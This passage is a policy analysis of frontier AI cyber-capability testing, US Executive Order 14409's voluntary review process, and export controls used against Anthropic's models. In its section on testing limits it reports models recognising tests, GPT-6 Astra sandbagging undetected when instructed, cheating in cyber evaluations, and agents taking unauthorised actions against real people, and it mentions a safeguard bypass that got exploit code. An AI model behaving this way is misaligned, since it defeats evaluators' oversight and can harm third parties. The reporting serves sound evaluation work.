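The uncertainty matters less if the question is whether the model can do the task at all, because one genuine success shows that it can. It also matters less if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate were 6.7%, the bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, an attacker who made ten attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate were 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance.

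A model that fails every test run may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate is 10%, it will fail all of ten runs 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If the rate is 20%, it will do so 11% of the time. To rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, testers need 29 failures in a row. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, they need 299. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A government can afford that, and testers with enough computers can do the runs at the same time.

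Comparisons between models need even more care. Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 to 6 between versions, but if the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 runs. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts according to Digital Today and three times according to a later UK AISI post, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

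These intervals account only for luck between runs of the same task. Repeating The Last Ones a thousand times would measure the success rate on that network precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model would do on another network. The o1 report's error bars measure variation between tasks but leave out the effect of a better agent.

### Limits and the testers' answers

Testing periods before release are short, and both joint reports from 2024 warned that users, who have more time, would probably discover techniques the institutes had missed. The institutes therefore planned further tests after release. OpenAI also concluded from the 2025 work that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch. Testing after release is sensible for a model on the developer's servers but much less useful for one with published weights. It also gives up the chance to change safeguards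 before anyone relies on them, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out when Claude Mythos 5.1 launched without a prior UK AISI test.

Testers can use a short window better by preparing before it opens and deciding which results need more runs. In 2026, UK AISI released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. It can keep testers from spending days on a task the model always solves, but it can't give them the time they need to invent a new kind of attack.

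Test results for an unfinished version of a model can soon be out of date. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its April report on the model. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a test attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. An official who had told operators of such equipment in April that the model couldn't finish this kind of attack would have had to correct the advice within weeks.

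UK AISI responded by testing the new checkpoint and stating clearly that the results came from a different version. This requires the developer to give testers later versions, ideally before release. If there isn't time for a full retest, testers can repeat the tasks that the model narrowly failed, since those results are the most likely to change.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results was that models can recognise a test. A model that detects signs of a simulation may treat the task as an evaluation and behave better than usual, or treat it as harmless and attack more freely. The 29.2% figure could therefore be too low or too high. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

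Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI found that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that the model can deceive a test, but not that it does so unprompted. Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that finds an unintended shortcut scores higher than its hacking skill warrants. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

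Testers respond by reading the records of individual runs, comparing methods for detecting sandbagging and making their simulations more realistic. More realism can also make tests more dangerous. In a 2026 exercise with 122 runs on seven models, UK AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI reported that some agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI noted that the instructions had not explained how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which made them safer but less like a real attack.

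Testers can also learn what to look for from real incidents. UK AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in assessing GPT-6 Astra, but acknowledged that it still needs ways to find failures that no previous model has shown.

After a model's release, users can give it more computing time, better software or help from a skilled person. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's results were still improving when attempts reached the 100-million-token limit. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running comparison of models. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do, so officials can't rely on those figures to estimate the most an attacker could achieve.

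Testers run some tasks with much larger budgets, publish the limit and treat the score as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI did this for Zero Energy and wrote that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. The range had taken five months to build, and UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Once every run succeeds, the range can't show how much better the next model is, so the institute needs a harder test ready before then.

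### What an official can conclude

Both 2024 reports warn against taking the results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes tested one version of each model over a short period. They measured a few abilities and, for Claude, some safeguards. The risk of a release also depends on who gets access, how well the developer monitors them, what harm they could do and how quickly others can fix the flaws the model exploits.

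Alarming results need the same caution. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed several other ways it differed from a normal company's systems.

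A finding helps the people deciding on a release if it states the model version, safeguards, task, token limit and number of attempts. For Mythos Preview, officials could have written, "With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the version we received took over a small, undefended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts." That finding supports recommending a limited preview first, while software companies repair their products. If the model had failed all ten attempts, officials could have reported the failures and the 31% upper limit on its success rate, but they could not have told the developer that the model was safe to release.

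## From advice to approval under Executive Order 14409

When testers find that a model can take over a small network, officials have a reason to recommend a limited preview, but the developer can ignore the recommendation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order set up a process in which developers could show their models to the government and work with officials to choose the first outside users, but it left the release decision with the developer. Less than four weeks after the signing, OpenAI held back a model because officials had asked it to.

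### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. They had to consult the White House and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and the Director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST helps to design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it.

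The order doesn't make clear who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. The director decides the threshold itself, but the order has developers "engage the Federal Government" to determine whether a model meets it. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) reads the order as giving the director the final say on individual models too. A developer that believes its model falls below the threshold needs to know whom to persuade. It also needs officials to share the threshold, which is classified.

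Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, and officials would have to rely on CAISI's testing agreements instead. The order also sets no score at which a developer should delay a release, and it doesn't require developers to respond to findings.

Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only three days would still be within the order. The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

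Developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The order has no rule for settling disagreements over partners, even though these are where a government request is most likely to turn into a veto.

Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence. It does not ban licensing altogether, because section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials treated the process as compulsory, a developer would therefore have to sue under another law or the Constitution, not the order itself.

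Officials can act on a test finding under this order without delaying the model's release. Section 2 creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse, working voluntarily with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to check software flaws and distribute repairs. It also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. If testers find that a model can break into a widely used type of server, they can warn the clearinghouse and suggest the server's manufacturer as a partner. The developer has to cooperate on the list of partners, but it can keep its release date.

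### Thirty days before partner access

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release. Many reports count back from the public release instead, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). DW and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, do the same.

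In the invented release calendar used earlier, partners get the model on day 60 and the public on day 90. Officials can start testing on day 30 if they count back from partner access, but only on day 60 if they count back from the public release. They would then start along with the partners, too late to influence who those partners are. The order also doesn't cover a developer that skips the preview and releases directly to the public. Officials would presumably count back from the public release in that case, but they should settle this with each developer beforehand.

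The government had considered a longer review. President Trump rejected an earlier draft on 21 May and cancelled the signing ceremony because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Mondaq also mentions the 90 days but does not call the review mandatory. Industry had sought 14 days. In the invented calendar, a 14-day window would open on day 46, after staff had used the model for 41 days. If testers needed ten days to prepare, they would have four left for testing.

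If The Next Web's account is right, the change from mandatory to voluntary review mattered more than the loss of 60 days. A mandatory review would have required developers to give testers the time the rule specified, but under the signed order officials have to negotiate for that time.

### GPT-5.6 from briefing to release

The first major test of the process came before the framework existed. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. A full 30-day window before the preview would have opened on 27 May, six days before the president signed the order.

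OpenAI began by showing government officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). No law required that briefing, and the company could still release the model to anyone it chose.

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Both offices advise the president on policy, and neither has a general power to forbid software releases.

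*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) relays a report by The Information that officials were worried about cyberattacks on public and military infrastructure, and about misuse by forces controlled by hostile governments and warlords. They reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before attackers got the model. These concerns would apply to any model that was good at hacking, so they don't explain why GPT-5.6 needed a government-approved list of customers.

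OpenAI's own tests gave mixed support for the request. OpenAI reported that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't anticipate every use of a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It might therefore have staggered the launch somewhat without being asked.

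But OpenAI also wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

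Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just gave officials a list. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI, reported that the government had to clear customers first. Kundu relays an account in which Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Altman's public complaint fits the Fortune and Kundu accounts better than the idea that OpenAI just gave officials a list, so officials probably could keep a company off it. They had not published any criteria for doing so.

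On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch date that night and made the models generally available on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

| Step | Who held the legal power | Who decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI briefs officials, before 26 June | OpenAI | OpenAI |
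| Officials ask for a limited preview, by 25 June | OpenAI | Officials proposed it and OpenAI agreed |
| Partners get access from 26 June | OpenAI | Probably both, with officials able to reject a customer |
| The administration gives its "green light", by 7 July | OpenAI, which needed no permission | The administration |
| General release, 9 July | OpenAI | OpenAI, once officials had agreed |

Officials appear to have decided who could use the model first and when the preview could end, although OpenAI kept the legal power to make those decisions throughout. The company said it agreed to the preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI was acting as though it needed permission when it limited this release to win a wider one later.

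OpenAI had reasons to believe that it did. Earlier in June, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a dispute with Washington could have worried investors. Nobody has reported a direct threat against OpenAI, and officials may not have needed to make one.

### The August framework and GPT-6 Astra

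The government kept reviewing models while agencies wrote the framework. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

By then, officials may also have been deciding who could use models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already shared with partners, which goes beyond asking for a temporary preview of a new model. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the two companies' frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays the report and writes that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary.

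A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources described the document discussed at that meeting as a draft, so companies may still have been able to suggest changes.

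The White House was still keeping the framework private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order identifies the topics the framework should cover, but not how the agencies handled them. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror the reviews already under way. If so, the agencies may have turned the informal practice of June and July into a standing procedure, possibly including government approval of customers.

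The meeting on 4 August also covered open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), though its sources gave no details. These models are hard to fit into a process built around partner access, because officials can't influence who uses a model once its weights are public.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The day before the release, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

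Altman's praise was much warmer than his comment on GPT-5.6. Officials may have dropped the part he disliked, or OpenAI may have negotiated the conditions privately before announcing a launch. He was also speaking in an interview with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had imposed the restrictions on Anthropic. His praise is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could have declined.

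A full 30-day review of Astra before 3 September would have started on 4 August, the day officials met companies to discuss the framework. If any trusted partner received Astra before the public did, the review should have started even earlier. So either the review started before companies had gone through the framework with officials, or the government took less than the full 30 days.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

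The White House maintains that the process is voluntary. The order supports this position, since it doesn't require companies to submit a model or penalize them for withholding one. OpenAI publicly agreed to the preview of GPT-5.6 and released the model within two weeks. Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

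Lawyers who advise companies are less sure that a client could refuse. Mondaq warns that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice" because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The risk to reputation doesn't by itself make the advice an order, since a company accepts some of that risk whenever it ignores expert advice. The threat of scrutiny is more coercive if officials might investigate a company because it declined, rather than because they had evidence against it.

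The order refers generally to the Constitution and the laws of the United States, but section 3 cites no statute that would let anyone forbid the release of a model. The lack of a cited statute makes the dispute harder to resolve because it supports the White House's claim that participation is voluntary, but also means that if officials do exert pressure, they do so without the limits a statute would set.

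Some opponents of regulation dislike the present process more than they might dislike an open one, because it is secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria for an evaluation, the identity of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind a result. Unlike a drug manufacturer, an AI developer waiting for a "green light" can't consult published grounds for refusal and has no right to a hearing. The secrecy also makes it hard to compare cases, so a company can't easily show that officials treated a rival better.

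Supporters of a binding system want the government to have more power and clearer rules for using it. On the day of the order, OpenAI published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", which calls for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, as well as independent audits and protections for whistleblowers. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had commercial motives as well as safety concerns, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

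OpenAI's position in early June is compatible with Altman's complaint later that month. A law could require developers to have their models tested without letting officials choose their customers or block a release. But the law would still have to specify what happens after a bad result. If the developer could release the model anyway, only the test would be compulsory. If it could not, the law would create a licence, and the developer would need deadlines and a right of appeal.

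On 4 October, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the group is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton said he wanted the government to be informed at each step without "holding people back". Taken literally, this means the government would receive reports but could not block releases. But he also compared the government to a "cop on the beat", and the companies he addressed had already seen the government restrict releases without a new law.

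The commitments that companies made at the White House in September do not settle the matter either. According to CNA, the signatories agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These measures could give the companies better evidence about their own models, but they do not give officials the right to approve a release or promise developers that they can refuse an informal request.

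The separation between testers and decision-makers may also be weakening. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Closer contact could help findings reach people who can act on them, and some supporters think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. But developers may share less with a testing centre if they think its staff report to the people who decide whether to restrict a release.

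### A test for telling advice from approval

Four questions help to classify a government review:

- Can the developer decline?
- What would it cost to decline?
- On what stated grounds is the government acting?
- How can the developer appeal?

The first two show whether the government has approval power in practice, and the other two show how well the process protects the developer if the government has that power. A government request is advice if the developer can safely ignore it and a licensing requirement if not, whether or not the government publishes its grounds and offers a hearing.

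The best evidence that a developer can decline is a case in which one did. Claude Mythos 5.1 launched without a prior test by UK AISI, so a developer could evidently go to market without the British institute's involvement. GPT-5.6 provides no such evidence because OpenAI agreed to the request. An official assessing a process should look for a refused test, a launch that went ahead despite a warning, or a partner that the developer added over an objection.

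Agreement alone does not show that a company was under pressure. One test is whether it would have acted the same way if someone with no power over it had provided the same information. If not, it was responding to the government's power rather than to the finding. OpenAI fixed the security weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and it would probably have done the same if a private researcher had reported them. But OpenAI's statement that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request suggests that it acted because of the government's power.

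To judge what a company risks by refusing a request, officials need to consider any agency that controls exports or contracts, as well as the office that made the request. The risk also varies between companies. A large developer can pay for lawyers and withstand a delay of several weeks. A smaller one may run out of money or lose its main customer, so a process that is voluntary for the large developer can be compulsory for the smaller one.

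When officials give specific grounds for a concern, the developer has something to dispute or fix. For example, if they write that a filter failed in 20 of 100 attempts, the company can repeat the test, repair the filter and ask them to look again. If they refer only to "security concerns", the company can't tell what would satisfy them. Officials sometimes have to withhold classified details, but they can still name the type of harm, the version they tested and the change they want.

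A developer that objects to a request needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the official who made it, and to get an answer before the delay makes the appeal pointless. Section 3 does not provide for this. A court may also have little to review if the government has issued no order and the company has formally agreed.

| Process | Can the developer decline? | Cost of declining | Stated grounds | Appeal |
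|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | Apparently | Lost technical help and possibly goodwill | Findings sent to the developer | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 preview | In law, yes; in practice, doubtful | Unstated, but export controls were a recent example | General security concerns | None in the order |
| GPT-6 Astra review | In law, yes; in practice, unclear | Unstated | Unpublished | None in the order |
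| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, if passed | No | Up to $10 million a day | A preliminary determination, then written findings | A hearing, then the courts |
| Drug approval | No | The manufacturer may not sell the drug | Listed in the statute | A hearing |

The GPT-5.6 preview looks like approval in practice, although it covered only the choice of customers and the timing, and lasted about two weeks. That judgement relies partly on anonymous sources, and it would be weaker if OpenAI had already planned a similar preview. There is too little public evidence to decide whether GPT-6 Astra also needed approval in practice. A review can also change category partway through. Testers may start by offering advice, then find something alarming and ask a more powerful office to contact the company.

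Officials who want to stay on the advisory side can say so in writing. After an imaginary test, they might send the developer this note:

> The version we tested took over our simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. We recommend that, for 21 days, you limit access to companies that can repair the affected software. You may decline, and this office will not ask another agency to act against you for doing so.

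The developer can check the finding, plan around the end date and see what it risks by refusing. But one office can't bind the president or the rest of the government. A developer would have more reason to trust the promise if the agencies with powers over exports and contracts signed it too.

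## Stopping a release with powers made for other purposes

An office that promises not to ask another agency to act against a developer gives up a real threat. Several US agencies can damage or stop a release using powers that Congress created to deal with exports, wars, government purchasing or consumer fraud. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide the same day.

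### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that blocked requests flagged as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

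At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it gave any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, relayed in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

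Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Asked in July whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

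Officials may have had another reason. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that they also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. The two problems need different remedies. A better classifier can close a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it would not stop a spy who is already using Mythos 5 through a trusted partner.

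Anthropic objected that the flaws in the report were minor and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to such attacks, so recalling models over narrow attacks would stop almost every new release. It later ran the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it because these models are available to customers.

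If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreign users an ability they could get elsewhere. Hoefer explains why officials might have acted anyway. They can restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. The first approach requires them to know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to administer and doesn't leave officials waiting for proof while the ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Commerce has not published a standard showing developers which approach it takes.

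The two sides talked daily after the shutdown, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Fable 5, which had been public for three days before the shutdown, was unavailable to the public for more than 18 days.

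Anthropic returned Fable 5 with a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and some users complained about this after the model's return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

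- earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as its own proposals and an extension of earlier work. But in the June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before he granted the exemption. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The government briefly had full approval power over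 these two models, under a law that doesn't mention AI releases.

### How export law reached a hosted model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The government uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules may allow. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

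To apply these provisions to Fable 5, Commerce had to make several assumptions, most of them disputed.

*The model is a controlled item.* Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Mayer Brown believes that Lutnick's letter was the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and points out that Lutnick did not identify the item that the model was needed to develop, produce or use. Commerce could have named certain hacking tools, which export rules already cover, but that would support restrictions on the model's hacking abilities more than on ordinary uses such as writing business letters.

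*The argument that using a model is an export.* A company that sends a file of weights to a customer in Canada has clearly exported something. If the customer queries a hosted model instead, the weights stay on the developer's server and only an answer crosses the border. BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

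Commerce might reply that an answer can itself contain controlled technology, such as working code for an attack. That would justify a rule against giving such answers to foreigners, but would not easily justify a ban on giving them any answers.

*Access inside the United States counts too.* Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The rule was written for cases such as a foreign engineer who learns to make a sensitive component and could take that knowledge home. The regulations don't count citizens, permanent residents or refugees with legal protection as "foreign persons", so the term covers fewer people than the "foreign nationals" in Anthropic's announcement.

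The rule applies to a developer's staff as well as its customers, and Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter therefore applied to internal deployment, which American testing agreements and state reporting laws barely address.

*The restriction can apply worldwide.* The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. An official worried about Chinese military intelligence could have written a narrower order, although a spy could have evaded it by using an account in a friendly country.

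Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching both models off. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees may also reach a model indirectly, through company software that sends it requests automatically. A wilful violation of the 2018 act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

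The same letter would have had much less effect on a developer that sold only to American companies whose staff it had already checked. The letter's power to stop a release came largely from Fable 5's huge public audience and the lack of warning. Developers can weaken this power by verifying their users in advance, though the users lose some privacy.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies, and whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily. A month later, Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review, and that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off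 that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer explains BIS's usual practice, but not why the notice requirement in section 4817 wouldn't apply.

### What export controls leave out

Export rules mostly exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The government therefore generally can't use these rules to stop people from copying or sharing a model's weights after the developer has published them. The January 2025 rule on model weights also did not cover published weights. It is less clear whether Commerce could use an is-informed letter to stop an American developer that had announced it would publish a model's weights but had not yet done so. The weights would still be secret when the letter arrived, but publishing them would make them exempt.

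The US government also has little power to stop releases by foreign developers. American export rules cover items from the United States and some foreign products made with American technology. In January 2025, Commerce put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a list that restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing may make it harder for Z.ai to get chips, but it did not stop the company from publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order against Anthropic. Commerce can separately ban certain communications technology from hostile countries. It could use that power to keep American businesses from buying a Chinese developer's services, but not to remove weights from computers around the world.

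Export control is strongest against an American company that hosts its model and has many foreign users. If the Commerce Department wants to restrict a capability that foreign rivals also offer, it will mostly restrict the American supplier.

### Other powers that could affect a release

*The Defense Production Act.* The government can use this law to demand information, as Commerce did under the 2023 reporting rule. It can also make companies fill its orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could demand priority use of a developer's computers, which might delay a launch by leaving less capacity for customers. They would have difficulty using these powers to ban a release. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution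 had given him that power.

*Emergency economic powers.* After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could stop a developer from selling to named foreign buyers, or stop Americans from dealing with a foreign developer. The act gives no obvious power over an American company that serves Americans. It also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on those exemptions when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would probably argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too, but it is far from certain that a court would agree.

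*Consumer-protection law.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, sue over unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court for an injunction. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. The FTC could act against a developer that lied about its safeguards, but it would have a much weaker case against one that described a model's hacking abilities honestly and released it anyway. An investigation also usually takes longer than the few weeks before a launch, so this power is better suited to punishing a misleading release than to preventing a dangerous one.

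*Government purchasing.* An agency can refuse to buy a model or make testing a condition of a contract. The Pentagon tried a stronger measure against Anthropic. Their dispute began before the export order.

### The supply-chain-risk dispute

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", without the company's bans on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were removing the company from the government's supply chain.

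The government did much more than end a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

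| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
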